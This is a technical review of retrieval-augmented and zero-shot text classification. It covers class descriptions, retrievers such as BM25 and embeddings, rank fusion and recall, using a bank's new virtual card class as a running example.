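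The reader model had not been trained on the unseen intents, but the message store contained labelled examples of them. REIC can only answer with an intent attached to one of the retrieved messages, so every correct answer about devices required a stored message with the right label. The test therefore resembles conditions some weeks after a launch, when staff have labelled enough messages to fill the store but nobody has retrained the reader model.

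The last row can be used to estimate how many errors better retrieval would not have fixed. Accuracy cannot exceed recall at k, so the accuracy of 0.573 on devices means that the correct intent was among the candidates for at least 57.3% of the messages. Claude scored 0.389 on devices in both experiments, which suggests that the store did not change between them. In that case, the reader trained only on third-party orders had the correct intent in its prompt but chose another for at least 29% of the device messages, and Claude did so for at least 18%.

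With the accuracies above, the fine-tuned reader gets more messages right in total than Claude as long as at least 52% of them concern the line it trained on. A bank that adds one class to 77 is far above that level. If 2% of its messages concerned the new class and the same accuracies applied, the fine-tuned reader would score 0.533 overall against 0.437 for Claude, but these overall scores would not show that it was worse on the new class.

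Fine-tuning could tie a reader to its training classes in several ways. The 17,458 messages cover about 70 intents, so each intent occurs about 250 times on average. The reader can reduce its training loss by memorising which messages go with which label, which leaves little incentive in training to use the retrieved examples. These memorised associations are useless for classifying devices. Training also makes the wording of the 70 familiar labels more probable in general, so any of them among the candidates has an advantage over an unfamiliar label. The device labels also have a new form, with four levels instead of the three in the training labels.

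The training prompts also differed from real ones because Zhang and colleagues cleaned the data so that the true intent was always in the retrieved list. The reader was therefore never trained on retrieval misses. This cannot explain the lower accuracy on its own, since a reader that must choose one of the retrieved candidates will be wrong after a miss however it was trained.

None of these explanations is certain, because the experiment did not include an untuned Mistral reader with retrieval. Claude may have outperformed the fine-tuned Mistral on devices only because it is the stronger model, and fine-tuning may still have improved Mistral's results there.

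*DeepTaxon* (2026) describes a system for identifying species from images. Its developers fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model to compare an image with retrieved examples, then replaced the stored images with ones from other datasets without changing the weights. The fine-tuned model scored 99.2% on flowers and 67.4% on aircraft, compared with 40.6% and 27.6% for the original model with retrieval. Flowers are close to what a species identifier trains on, but aircraft are not, so the model had learned something about comparing images that carried over to new classes.

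Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, found a similar effect in models that carry out tasks step by step in simulated households and science lessons. They trained the models on easy types of task and kept the hard types for testing. Models fine-tuned with retrieved records of earlier attempts in their prompts did substantially better on the hard types.

Fine-tuning can therefore teach a model to use retrieved material, but REIC's training may have rewarded memorising labels more than reading the examples. An operator could remove most of that reward by giving the classes new random names in each training prompt, so that the model can learn what the names mean only from the retrieved examples. The safest check is to test the reader on classes left out of its training data, before and after fine-tuning.

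### Leaving classes out on purpose

The two unseen hydropower categories were in the test because their first examples happened to date from 2017. Researchers who remove classes deliberately can test as many as they like and compare the results with those of a model trained on all the classes.

*Beyond Sentiment Classification* (2026) describes a test of this kind for models that rate the intensity of emotions in text. For each emotion in turn, the researchers removed its examples and fine-tuned a model on the rest. They also removed the emotion from the validation data, which is used to choose the best version of a model, to avoid picking the version that happened to do best on the supposedly unseen emotion. The models rated most of the missing emotions with some success, but Mistral-7B was less reliable and sometimes rated unrelated emotions or left out the missing one.

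The same procedure would work on the hydropower data. Yoon and colleagues could remove the examples of each of the 33 common categories in turn and retrain BERT and the detector each time. This would provide 33 unseen categories with many test paragraphs each and show whether the hybrid's detector still finds obligations of a kind absent from its training data.

A test also has to offer the seen classes as possible answers. If the bank tests its system only on messages about three new products and offers only those three as options, the system cannot misclassify a virtual card request as "order a card". Researchers call a test with both kinds of class as options generalised zero-shot learning. *A statistical approach to bias in zero-shot learning* (2026) describes a handwriting recognition test in which a system must identify each image as one of 8,407 words, 509 of which had no training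 images. An existing system was right on 93% of images of seen words and 77% of images of unseen words, and the researchers attribute the gap to a bias towards seen words.

The harmonic mean combines accuracy on seen and unseen classes into one score, equal to twice their product divided by their sum. For accuracies of 0.93 and 0.77 it is 0.84, almost the same as the ordinary average of 0.85. The difference is larger when a system does much worse on one group. A classifier with 95% accuracy on seen classes and 10% on unseen ones has an ordinary average of 0.53 and a harmonic mean of 0.18. In REIC's test, the fine-tuned reader has a harmonic mean of 0.37 and Claude with retrieval has 0.41, so Claude ranks first even though the fine-tuned reader does better on seen intents.

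Real lists of classes grow gradually, and *GORAG* (2025) reproduces this by adding classes to a set of scientific abstracts in up to eight rounds, with one or five labelled examples per class. The accuracy of plain retrieval dropped significantly between the first round and the eighth, while *GORAG*'s own method, which organises the stored material as a graph, held up better. Accuracy can drop because later classes may be harder and because every added class gives the system one more wrong answer to choose. These two effects are difficult to separate. Testing the original classes again after each round would show how much the additions reduce accuracy on them.

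### Invented and renamed classes

A model learns about classes such as "fear" and "water quality" in pretraining, even when it has no labelled examples of them. To reproduce the case of the bank's made-up procedure, researchers have to invent classes or hide the names of real ones.

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) includes a small test of a seven-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to sort test questions by subject. After the fine-tuning, the authors added an invented subject called Magic, with eight subcategories. GPT-5 wrote 110 questions and answers about it, such as what the spell "Lumora Spiralis" does, and the authors kept 102 after checking them. The classifier necessarily got none right when its prompt did not mention Magic. When the prompt described the new categories, the classifier recognised the subject in 94% of cases and the subcategory in 82%, without further training.

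This result shows that a model fine-tuned on a fixed list of classes can still use a new one, which makes REIC's loss on devices look less like a general rule. The test is fairly easy, though, because Magic is an invented category but a familiar idea, and the word "spell" in a question nearly gives the answer away. All the test questions are about Magic, so the test does not measure how often the classifier would now put ordinary questions there by mistake. The descriptions were already in the prompt, so no retriever had to find them.

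*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) uses a stricter method. It takes a hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects and replaces every noun, adjective and verb with a nonsense word, so that dogs become "gruds" and mammals "abmes". Models readily drew correct conclusions about these categories when the facts were in the prompt. The questions tested reasoning about relations, such as which group includes which, and did not ask models to label texts. Still, the result suggests that unfamiliar names are not a serious obstacle when the facts are in the prompt.

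Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, tested labelling directly by generating customer support tickets and inventing seven rules for routing them, such as escalating a ticket when the customer has a certain plan and asks for a refund. Each rule appeared only in an option's definition, so a model had to read the definition to succeed. The two options were named "escalate" and "hold" in one version and "A" and "B" in another. In a third version, the names were swapped so that they contradicted the definitions. Random guessing would be right half the time.

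Most of the models did better with the names "A" and "B" than with the meaningful names, by 15 percentage points in the main comparison. With swapped names, one model fell to 53%, close to guessing. Azizi and colleagues traced this to how the software writes the options into the model's input. The affected models received each name followed by its definition, while the unaffected one received only the definition. Without changing any weights, removing the names from the input made the affected models completely insensitive to them, and adding names to the unaffected model's input created the problem. The specialised models in this test have only 322 to 421 million parameters, but a general language model with seven billion also did worse with meaningful names.

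Ordinary benchmarks would not have shown this. On standard classification tasks, one of the affected models was about 85% accurate with or without the definitions, because it could classify from the class names alone.

The experiment is mildly encouraging for the bank's made-up procedure, whose name is as uninformative to the reader as "A" or "B". A class with an ordinary name and an unusual rule is at greater risk. If "urgent request" at this bank covers only messages from business customers, the reader may put every message that sounds urgent in that class. The bank can reduce this risk by giving the reader only letters and definitions and having its software turn the chosen letter back into a class name.

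All three experiments with invented or renamed classes put the relevant text in the prompt, so they measure only how well the model uses that text. A retrieval system would first have to rank the made-up procedure's description among the top k results for the right messages. Customers will not use the procedure's name, so the match depends on whether the description uses their words.

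## What a class description has to say

If a class has only a name, the retriever and reader have to rely on the ordinary meaning of its words. The bank's staff may use those words more narrowly or broadly, and customers may not use them at all. A description can help with both problems, depending on what it includes.

Suppose the bank is choosing between three entries for its virtual card class:

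1. The name alone, "Virtual card request".
2. The name with a dictionary definition: "A request for a payment card that exists only in digital form."
3. The name with a definition, inclusions and exclusions: "The customer wants a card number without a plastic card, usually to pay online. This includes replacing a stolen virtual card number. It excludes failed payments with a virtual card ('declined payment') and using a new plastic card on a phone before it arrives ('card delivery')."

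The table shows how a reader might sort five invented messages with each entry.

| Message | Correct class | Name | Dictionary definition | Inclusions and exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can I get a card number just for online shopping? | Virtual card request | Wrong (order a card) | Right | Right |
| My virtual card was refused at the checkout. | Declined payment | Wrong (virtual card request) | Right | Right |
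| Someone stole my online card number. Can I have a new one? | Virtual card request | Wrong (lost card) | Wrong (lost card) | Right |
| Can I use my new card on my phone until it arrives? | Card delivery | Right | Wrong (virtual card request) | Right |
| Please close my virtual card. | Lost card | Wrong (virtual card request) | Wrong (virtual card request) | Wrong (virtual card request) |

The name gives the wrong class for the first two messages because the first customer does not use the word "virtual" and the second does. The dictionary definition corrects both errors but causes a new one on the fourth message, which concerns a plastic card that exists only in digital form for a few days. The correct classes for the third and fifth messages depend on how the bank divides its work. The staff who issue virtual cards also replace stolen numbers, and the staff who block lost cards also close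 virtual ones. The author of the third entry recorded the first arrangement but did not think of customers who want to close a card.

### Conventions that a name leaves out

Annotators, the people who label data, follow similar conventions, which label names rarely reveal. Šuppa and Kopčan tried to measure how often this matters. When they replaced published models with the commercial model Jev, it scored below the original method on 34 of 46 test sets. They assigned each shortfall one main cause. For 18 of the 34, it was an annotation convention that the label name does not state. Large label sets accounted for four, Jev's rounding of probabilities for one, and other or unclear causes for eleven. The count of 18 is rough, because a language model drafted the causes and its agreement with the researcher who checked them was 0.67, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

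One of the 18 is a dataset of implicit hate speech with a label called "Incitement to Violence". The annotators used it for posts that promote hate groups or the supremacy of the poster's own group, whether or not the posts call for violence. Jev applied the label literally and gave it to 85 test posts, while the annotators gave it to 150.

If unstated conventions cause the errors, stating them should remove some. Šuppa and Kopčan used a search program to improve their questions to Jev, and found 65 sentences in the improved questions that state a convention. Adding only these sentences to the original questions raised the score by 2.5 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 4.4), about a sixth of the 14.4 points gained with the complete improved questions. The rest of the gain came from other changes, such as showing Jev similar labelled examples and fitting a small statistical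 model to its answers.

Šuppa and Kopčan could not tell from a task's description whether its label names would be enough. Jev matched the original method on some tasks that had detailed annotation guidelines, but fell short on many that lacked them. A bank has to test its class names on real messages to find out which need more explanation.

### Dictionary definitions and definitions from the data

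*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) compares class names, dictionary definitions and definitions based on the data. RVL-CDIP is a collection of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, sorted into 16 types such as memo, invoice and budget. Its creators never published criteria for these types, so Larson and Leach read 1,000 pages of each and wrote criteria to fit what they found.

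Some of the findings are hard to guess from the class names. Business cards count as résumés, and press releases occur more often under "presentation" than under "news article". Scanned cheques made up 8.8% of the budget pages and 3.8% of the invoice pages, so the criteria assign cheques to "budget".

Larson and Leach then gave four language models the text of 38,377 test pages, which a text recognition program had extracted from the scans. None of the models had been trained on the collection. One prompt contained only the 16 class names. Another added a dictionary definition to each, such as "an itemized bill for goods sold or services provided" for an invoice. The third used definitions based on the pages, so that "budget" covered cheques and requests for campaign contributions. The table gives the percentage accuracy with each prompt.

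| Model | Names only | Dictionary definitions | Definitions from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.6 | 67.8 | 73.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 64.6 | 64.8 | 70.6 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 62.3 | 58.6 | 63.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 57.0 | 55.1 | 54.6 |

Dictionary definitions made no measurable difference to the first two models, in a test large enough to rule out an effect of half a point, and lowered the accuracy of the other two. Definitions from the data improved the first two models by about six points. The prompts were of similar length, so prompt length does not explain the improvement. Larson and Leach interpret the gap between the two kinds of definition as a measure of how much of the task consists of the collection's own filing habits. Knowing these habits removed 19% of the errors Llama 4 Maverick made when given only class names.

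Larson and Leach found support for this reading when they repeated the test on 1,001 pages from other sources, which have the same types of document but not the tobacco collection's conventions. The definitions from the data no longer helped. The changes for Llama 4 Maverick (up 0.5 points) and gpt-oss-20b (down 1.1) were within the margin of error, and Qwen 3 32B's accuracy fell from 85.4% to 81.6%. A bank that copies its class descriptions from another bank could lose accuracy in the same way.

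Given only the class names, the models scored about 20 points higher on the outside pages than on the tobacco pages. The outside pages are more recent and cover only 12 of the 16 types, so filing habits may not explain the whole difference. Still, the models can clearly recognize an invoice, and many of their errors on the tobacco pages come from which pages are labeled as invoices in that collection.

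Larson and Leach also estimate that 10.5% of the collection's labels are wrong, so part of the gain could have come from definitions that help a model reproduce mistakes. Scoring against corrected labels did not reduce the gain, and Llama 4 Maverick rose from 72.8% with names to 79.9% with definitions. However, Larson and Leach corrected the labels using the same criteria on which they based the definitions, so the corrected labels favour these definitions too. The definitions in the prompt also mistakenly put quotations and estimates under "invoice", whereas the final criteria put them under "budget".

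No definition helps if the input lacks the information that decides the class. Two of the 16 types, "handwritten" and "file folder", depend on what a page looks like. Jev recognised 3% of handwritten pages from their text and 49% when it received an image instead. A bank has the same problem if "urgent request" covers only business customers and the message does not show the customer's account type. The system then has to add the account type to the prompt.

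### When the name is a code

Some labels are bare codes. If the bank calls its virtual card class "VC-2", both the retriever and the reader have to rely entirely on the description to tell what the class covers.

Published tests of large technical label sets come close to this situation. One task in Šuppa and Kopčan's collection is to match texts about computer security to a catalogue of 737 attack techniques. Jev received the names and descriptions of the techniques and ranked the right one first for 44% of the texts. The published model, which had learned the techniques from labelled examples, did so for 77%. On another task, with 1,154 codes for problems with medical devices, Jev's macro F1 was 32.9 out of 100, against 54.0 for the published method.

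The tests do not separate the effect of obscure names from that of having many labels. Jev reached a median of 87% of the published score on test sets with up to ten possible answers, and 61% on those with a hundred or more. A set of 737 techniques has both obscure names and many labels, while a bank that gives one class in 78 a code name has only the problem of an obscure name.

Azizi and colleagues' test with options named "A" and "B" suggested that a code with a good description may even be safer for the reader than an ordinary name. But a code contributes nothing to the retriever's embedding, so an operator can rename such a class before writing its description. Walshe, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Labelling with Open-source LLMs using Dynamic Label Schema Integration*, had a language model rename classes even in BANKING77, because they thought some of the names did not reflect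 their classes well.

### Descriptions by a language model

Walshe and colleagues also had the language model Mistral 7B write a description of about 50 words for each class, based on a few labelled training examples. Their system ranks the classes by similarity to the text, then asks the same model about one class at a time, starting with the most similar, and assigns the first class to which the model answers yes. Adding descriptions to the class names raised macro F1 from 55.6 to 68.3 out of 100 on BANKING77 and from 25.2 to 51.2 on Wikipedia articles in 14 classes. Scores also rose on the other two datasets, news and requests to a voice assistant. Part of the gain came from the retriever, which ranked the right class first more often when each entry included the description.

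Wu and colleagues' method, SLKR (Semantic Label Knowledge Retrieval), produces class descriptions without labelled examples. It gives GPT-5.6 Sol only the class names and a description of the task. It uses separate prompts to generate the definitions, keywords and boundary rules that make up the entries. In a test on scientific abstracts, for example, a boundary rule could separate computer science from electrical engineering by whether a study centres on algorithms and software or on circuits and devices.

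Once the retriever has chosen 15 classes for a text, it takes the boundary rules between any two of those classes and picks the five that best match the text. The reader receives these rules together with the 15 definitions.

The table shows the accuracy of two small readers on BANKING77 as the prompt includes more of this material. The second row uses Gen-Z, an earlier method that describes every class.

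| Material in the prompt | Qwen3.5-4B | Ministral-3-3B |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 names | 68.8 | 61.2 |
| All 77 names with descriptions | 73.0 | 65.9 |
| 15 retrieved names with definitions | 77.1 | 67.8 |
| The same with 5 boundary rules | 77.5 | 73.4 |

For both models, the first gain of more than four points came from describing the classes. Boundary rules added only 0.4 points for Qwen, about 12 of the 3,080 test messages, but 5.7 points for Ministral, about 175 messages. Wu and colleagues suggest that material from a strong model makes up for what a weak one lacks. With only two models tested, the difference could also be a peculiarity of one of them.

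Choosing the right rules mattered more than having many. With Qwen, five rules picked at random gave 76.7%, slightly worse than none. Including every eligible rule gave 77.5%, the same as the five best, but took 2,510 tokens per message instead of 350. Wu and colleagues did not test removing only the keywords, so the keywords' contribution is unknown.

The other three datasets contain scientific abstracts in 143 research areas, requests to a digital assistant in 150 classes, and books in several languages from 38 disciplines. With Qwen as the reader, SLKR was the most accurate of the six methods on all four datasets. With Ministral, it was the most accurate on three and came slightly behind a prompt with retrieved labelled examples on the assistant requests. On the books, selecting five rules did substantially better than including them all, although that test has only 179 books.

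GPT-5.6 Sol wrote dictionary-style definitions from the class names, and they helped, whereas dictionary definitions did nothing for Llama 4 Maverick on the tobacco pages. Several differences could explain this. Wu and colleagues used readers with three and four billion parameters, which may have learned less about terms such as "top-up". GPT-5.6 Sol was also given all 77 names together, so it could distinguish similar classes in its definitions, and the customer messages may follow the class names more closely than the tobacco pages do. Finally, BANKING77 has been public since 2020, so GPT-5.6 Sol may have seen its labelled messages in pretraining, in which case its definitions could reflect some of the dataset's conventions even though no one supplied examples. Definitions of a bank's own new class would not have this benefit.

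### Descriptions that lower accuracy

A longer description can make a classifier worse. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, tested this by changing a definition piece by piece. They collected 20 definitions of hate speech from research papers, social media policies, official documents and chatbots, and identified 14 recurring elements, such as the target of the attack. They then built 17 definitions, using one standard phrase for each element, and asked three language models to classify texts as hate speech or not.

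The table gives macro F1 on HateCheck, a set of 3,901 short texts that test specific skills, such as recognising a slur with altered spelling.

| Model | No definition | HateCheck's own definition | Best of the 17 definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 84.8 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 78.6 | 75.1 | 81.7 |
| Flan-T5 XL | 72.2 | 76.0 | 76.3 |

Llama 3 did best without any definition. Melis and colleagues suspect that HateCheck was in its training data and that it had therefore learned many of the answers. That cannot be the only reason, because it also did best without a definition on a sample of real social media posts, and so did Mistral. Flan-T5 did better with almost any definition. The last column reports the best of 17 definitions, picked by their test scores, so it overstates the advantage of a definition chosen in advance. All three models are small and at least two years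 old, and stronger ones might respond differently.

Llama 3 labelled more texts as hate speech when it had a definition, so it missed fewer hateful texts but flagged more harmless ones. Mistral tended to miss hateful texts. A clause explaining that hate can be implicit, through irony, stereotypes or coded language, raised its score on HateCheck from 76.9 to 80.7. When Melis and colleagues instead added an exception for offensive remarks about someone's personality or opinions, the score fell to 76.0, and scores on the other two datasets also fell. As intended, the exception reduced Mistral's errors on harmless texts that look hateful, from 34.8% with no definition to 23.3%, but Mistral probably also labelled more hateful texts as harmless.

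The same could happen with the bank's third entry, whose exclusion for failed payments could keep out a message such as "My payment failed because the shop only takes cards, so can I have a virtual one?" An operator who adds an exclusion should therefore test it on messages that belong in the class as well as those it is meant to keep out.

A clearer definition also does not prevent every kind of error. Texts that quote a hateful remark to condemn it remained difficult for all the models, and Llama 3 misclassified about 94% of them.

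Wording matters even when the content stays the same. The social media dataset's own definition has the same elements as Melis and colleagues' basic definition, but Llama 3 scored 74.2 with one and 70.7 with the other. That 3.5-point difference is as large as many of the gains from adding new information, so a comparison of two descriptions needs to test several wordings of each to show that the extra content helped.

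If a class description is too broad, the model may assign the class messages that belong to other classes. Walshe and colleagues found that their system put many news articles in the category "World News" because nearly any story could fit it. A long prompt can also be a problem. When they put the names and descriptions of all 77 banking classes into one prompt, Mistral 7B reached a macro F1 of 4.0 out of 100. Qwen3.5-4B later handled the same kind of prompt in Wu and colleagues' test, so the failure was specific to Mistral 7B. Mistral 7B was also the only one of the four models on the tobacco pages that did worse with definitions from the data than with names alone.

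### Writing a description before there are examples

Many of the descriptions that helped most came from labelled data. Larson and Leach had read 16,000 training pages, and Walshe and colleagues showed their model labelled examples. Šuppa and Kopčan's search used 500 labelled training examples, and several hundred more to choose among the results. Of the 24 sets of questions it produced, 16 included a convention missing from the original question. The bank has no comparable data on the day it launches virtual cards.

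Methods that refine descriptions automatically depend most heavily on labels. In *Iterative Definition Refinement for Zero-Shot Classification via LLM-Based Semantic Prototype Optimization*, Rehmat, Saeed and colleagues (2026) classify web pages by comparing each page's embedding with those of the category definitions, without a reader. A language model writes the first definitions. The system then classifies labelled pages, gives the language model the score and asks it for better definitions of at most two sentences each. It repeats this cycle many times without changing the embedding model.

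Rehmat and colleagues tried three versions, which differ in what else the language model receives:

- a random labelled page
- pages from the categories that the system confuses most often
- those pages, and also earlier definitions with their scores

The last version sometimes accepts definitions that score worse, because always insisting on an improvement can leave the search stuck with definitions that no small change improves. If the new score is lower than the best so far by ΔE, the system accepts the new definitions with probability

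P = exp(−ΔE / T)

where T is a "temperature" that falls as the search goes on. Suppose the best macro F1 so far is 0.80 and a new set of definitions scores 0.78, so that ΔE is 0.02. With T at 0.1, the value that Rehmat and colleagues suggest for the start, the probability is exp(−0.2), or 82%. With T at 0.01, their suggested minimum, it is exp(−2), or 14%. Early in the search the system accepts most small setbacks, and near the end it rejects nearly all of them.

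They report that refinement improved classification consistently across 13 embedding models. It used 200 labelled pages per category to find errors and at least as many to track progress, which comes to 4,000 pages for the ten categories in their own dataset. A class with hundreds of labelled examples is no longer unseen, and Casanueva and colleagues' fine-tuned BERT did well on BANKING77 with far fewer. Refined definitions still have advantages over fine-tuning, since staff can read and correct them and adding a class does not require retraining. But the results don't show how well a description works when it is first used.

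Descriptions based on labelled examples may also look better in tests than they are. About a third of RVL-CDIP's test pages have a near-copy among the training pages, from which Larson and Leach derived their criteria. On the test pages without a near-copy, the definitions from the data improved Llama 4 Maverick by 4.0 points instead of 6.2, and gpt-oss-20b by 4.1 instead of 6.0. Qwen 3 32B lost 1.1 points instead of gaining 1.3. The pages with near-copies are mostly standard forms, so the definitions could suit those better. Another possible reason is that the criteria cover the kinds of page Larson and Leach had seen.

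The evidence is thinner and more mixed when no labelled examples are used. The best result is Wu and colleagues' gains on BANKING77. Šuppa and Kopčan had a language model rewrite eight of their questions from the task definition alone. Three of the rewritten questions scored clearly higher, four made no reliable difference and one did far worse. On the hate speech dataset with the "Incitement to Violence" label, the score rose from 41.9 to 53.2, more than half of the gain from the full search with labelled examples, which reached 61.2. On the question about the language of student essays, the score fell from 35.6 to 7.6, though the original question had the advantage of score cut-offs fitted to labelled essays. The reported scores are also for the best of several rewrites, and an operator needs some labelled texts to know which rewrite is best.

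Walshe and colleagues, most of whom worked at JPMorgan Chase, also tested their system on the bank's customer messages, which have 61 categories described by subject experts. It labelled 70.7% of the messages, and its micro F1 on those was 61.5 out of 100, which did not meet the bank's requirements. On BANKING77, with descriptions based on examples, it labelled 88.7% of messages with a micro F1 of 74.7. The bank's messages may be harder to classify. The effect of the experts' descriptions is unknown because Walshe and colleagues did not run the system on the bank's messages with category names alone.

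Having no examples matters less for a real new class than for an unseen class in a benchmark. In a benchmark, annotators have already decided where cheques or stolen card numbers belong, and a description scores well if its writer guesses those decisions. For a class that the bank has just created, nobody has made these decisions yet. Whoever writes the description can make them, and the staff who later label messages can follow the same text.

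The descriptions will still miss some cases, like the customer who wants to close a virtual card. Even after reading 16,000 pages, Larson and Leach kept revising their criteria during a two-year review of the whole collection, whenever the annotators met a page that the criteria did not settle. In the first weeks, the bank's staff can likewise read the messages that the system classified wrongly or with low confidence, decide where each belongs and add a sentence to the entry. A few dozen messages may be enough, because a person can notice a missing rule from a single example.

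Adding a class can also make existing descriptions wrong. Before the launch, the "lost card" entry could correctly include every stolen card number. Afterwards, stolen virtual card numbers belong to the new class, and unless the old entry changes, a message about one would fit both entries in the model's prompt. The bank therefore has to edit the "lost card" entry on the same day, and probably the "order a card" entry too.

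## Finding the right candidates

The reader receives a class description only if the retriever ranks it among the top k. Ranking is difficult because the description is so different from the text being classified. A customer writes one line about a problem, while the bank's fullest entry for virtual cards has more than 40 words and describes the class from the staff's point of view. With long documents, the description can be the shorter text. A patent abstract fills a paragraph, but the official definition of its class can be as short as "Explosives; matches".

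General embedding models add a second difficulty. They place texts on the same topic close together, and all of the bank's classes share a topic, so the distinctions the bank cares about may be faint or missing in the embeddings. For example, the bank sends requests to close a virtual card to the staff who block lost cards, which no general model could have learned. Gupta and colleagues describe the same problem for classification schemes in general, where two neighbouring classes can have distant embeddings, so the retriever returns one and misses the other.

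Some class definitions contain nothing a retriever can match to a document. In the scheme used in *Large Language Models, Encoder Architectures and Hybrid Approaches for Patent Classification* (Emer, Lippi and colleagues, 2026), the third most common class in the training data is defined as "Technical subjects covered by former US classification", which no patent abstract resembles.

### Word search and embedding search

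The older way to match texts is to count the words they share. The standard formula, BM25, adds up a score for each word of the message that also occurs in the entry:

score = Σ weight(w) × f × (a + 1) / (f + a × (1 − b + b × L / M))

Here f is how often the word w occurs in the entry, L is the entry's length and M is the average length of all entries. The constants a and b are often 1.2 and 0.75. The weight is larger for rarer words. A simple version is log(N / n), where N is the number of entries and n is the number that contain the word. If "card" occurs in 40 of the bank's 78 entries and "online" in 3, their weights are 0.67 and 3.26. In an entry of average length, one occurrence multiplies the weight by 1, and two multiply it by only 1.38. In an entry twice as long, one occurrence multiplies it by 0.71.

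Word search fails when the customer and the bank use different words. "Is there a Visa just for the internet?" shares only "a" and "the" with the virtual card entry. An embedding model can match them because it has learned that "internet" and "online" have similar meanings. Word search does better with names missing from the embedding model's training data. If the bank sells its virtual card as "Nimbus", that word in a customer's message matches the entry exactly, whereas the embedding model may connect it with clouds.

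Most embedding retrievers reduce each text to a single vector, but ColBERT keeps one vector per token. For each token of the message, it finds the most similar token in the entry, then adds up these similarities, so a single informative word is less likely to be lost in an average. E5, which Emer and colleagues used, handles the mismatch between messages and entries by putting the word "query" before each message and "passage" before each entry.

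Zhang and colleagues compared four retrievers in REIC, their system for Amazon's customer messages. They had fine-tuned the reader on both lines of business, so the comparison measures accuracy on intents the reader had seen in training.

| Retriever | What it compares | Third-party orders | Devices and digital | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Shared words | 0.521 | 0.537 | 0.532 |
| Contriever | One vector per text | 0.450 | 0.461 | 0.457 |
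| ColBERTv2 | One vector per token | 0.503 | 0.560 | 0.542 |
| MPNet | One vector per text | 0.545 | 0.573 | 0.564 |

Contriever and MPNet work in the same way but score almost 11 points apart, so an embedding model's training can matter more than its type. MPNet's developers trained it on a billion sentence pairs. BM25, which needs no training, came within about three points of MPNet.

The ranking may not hold when the retriever searches class descriptions. REIC's store holds past customer messages, so each retriever compared one customer's wording with another's, which is the easiest case for word search. The table shows the accuracy of the whole system, not recall. Zhang and colleagues do not state whether they retrained the reader for each retriever. If they trained it once, on MPNet's candidates, the comparison favours MPNet.

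### Combining two rankings

Since the two kinds of search fail on different messages, a system can run both. Adding their scores does not work well, because a cosine never exceeds 1 and a BM25 score has no upper limit. Reciprocal-rank fusion uses only the positions in the two rankings. Wu and colleagues give each class the score

q = 1 / (c + r₁) + λ / (c + r₂)

where r₁ is its rank in the embedding search, r₂ is its rank in the word search, c is a constant and λ sets how much the word search counts. They match the message's embedding against the class definitions, and its words against the class names and a list of keywords.

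Suppose a customer asks, "How do I get one of those disposable Visa numbers?" The example below uses invented ranks, λ = 1, and c = 60, which is a common choice.

| Class | Embedding rank | Word rank | Fused score | Fused rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual card request | 2 | 2 | 0.03226 | 1 |
| Visa or Mastercard | 4 | 1 | 0.03202 | 2 |
| Order a card | 1 | 5 | 0.03178 | 3 |
| Card delivery | 3 | 4 | 0.03150 | 4 |
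| Change PIN | 6 | 3 | 0.03102 | 5 |
| Lost card | 5 | 6 | 0.03054 | 6 |

Neither search ranks the right class first, but the fused ranking does, because it favors classes that rank fairly well in both. The constant c controls how strongly it favors them. With c = 0, a first place is worth twice as much as a second, and "virtual card request" drops to third, behind "Visa or Mastercard" and "order a card".

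Fusion can also remove the right class from the candidates. Suppose the embedding search ranks a class first, but the customer uses none of its words and the word search ranks it 70th of 78. Its fused score is 1/61 + 1/130 = 0.0241, while a class ranked 20th in both searches scores 2/80 = 0.025, so the right class could fall out of the top 15. Lowering λ to 0.25 puts the right class back ahead, with 0.0183 against 0.0156. This problem is especially likely for a newly launched product, because the bank does not yet know what customers will call it. Wu and colleagues do not report recall for either search alone, so it is unclear how much fusion helped them.

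### Measuring recall

When a text can have several correct classes, recall at k has to count partial success. *BEIR* (2021), a collection of tests for search systems, gives the usual definition, which is the share of each text's correct items that appear in the top k, averaged over all texts. A text with more than k correct items can never score 1. For example, some patents have 18 classes, so ten candidates can cover at most 56% of them. *BEIR* therefore also uses a capped version, which divides by k when a text has more than k correct items.

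Missing candidates limit F1 as well as accuracy. Kumar (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers*, derives the limit. If the retriever finds a share ρ of all correct labels, a perfect reader would assign exactly those labels and no others. Its precision would be 1 and its recall ρ, so

micro F1 ≤ 2ρ / (1 + ρ).

The table lists recent measurements of retrievers that were not trained on labelled examples from the task, so every class was unseen. The last column shows the average result of choosing k classes at random.

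| Texts | Classes | k | Recall at k | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank messages | 77 | 15 | 97.2% | 19% |
| Requests to a digital assistant | 150 | 15 | 97.5% | 10% |
| Scientific abstracts | 143 | 15 | 95.9% | 10% |
| Books | 38 | 15 | 98.3% | 39% |
| Shop products | 351 | 20 | 92.4% | 6% |
| European Union laws | 100 | 32 | 31.2% | 32% |

The first four rows are from Wu and colleagues, the fifth from Gupta and colleagues, and the last from Kumar. The first five show that a general retriever can find unseen classes reliably when the class names have a plain meaning.

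Kumar's result is no better than chance. Kumar recommends stronger retrievers, but the more likely cause is a fault in the texts being compared, such as label texts with little meaning. By the formula, recall of 31.2% limits micro F1 to about 0.47. The language models Kumar tested scored 0.08 to 0.12 on these laws, so they also did badly with the correct labels they received.

The difficulty of retrieval in a specialised field is probably closer to that in *IFRS Compliance Verification*, where even fine-tuned retrievers left the correct unseen accounting regulation out of their top 15 in more than half of the cases.

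### Choosing k

Each extra candidate adds less recall than the one before. On the bank messages, Wu and colleagues measured recall of 74.7% with three candidates, 83.5% with five, 94.3% with ten and 97.2% with fifteen. Each added class raised recall by an average of 4.4 points between three and five candidates but only 0.6 points between ten and fifteen, while adding about 60 words of description to every prompt.

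Zhang and colleagues settled on ten retrieved messages. Accuracy barely rose beyond that number, while the time to classify each message kept increasing because their reader scores every candidate intent. Ten retrieved messages can cover fewer than ten intents, since several may have the same label. A system that stores examples therefore has to retrieve more items than one that stores descriptions to give its reader the same number of candidate intents.

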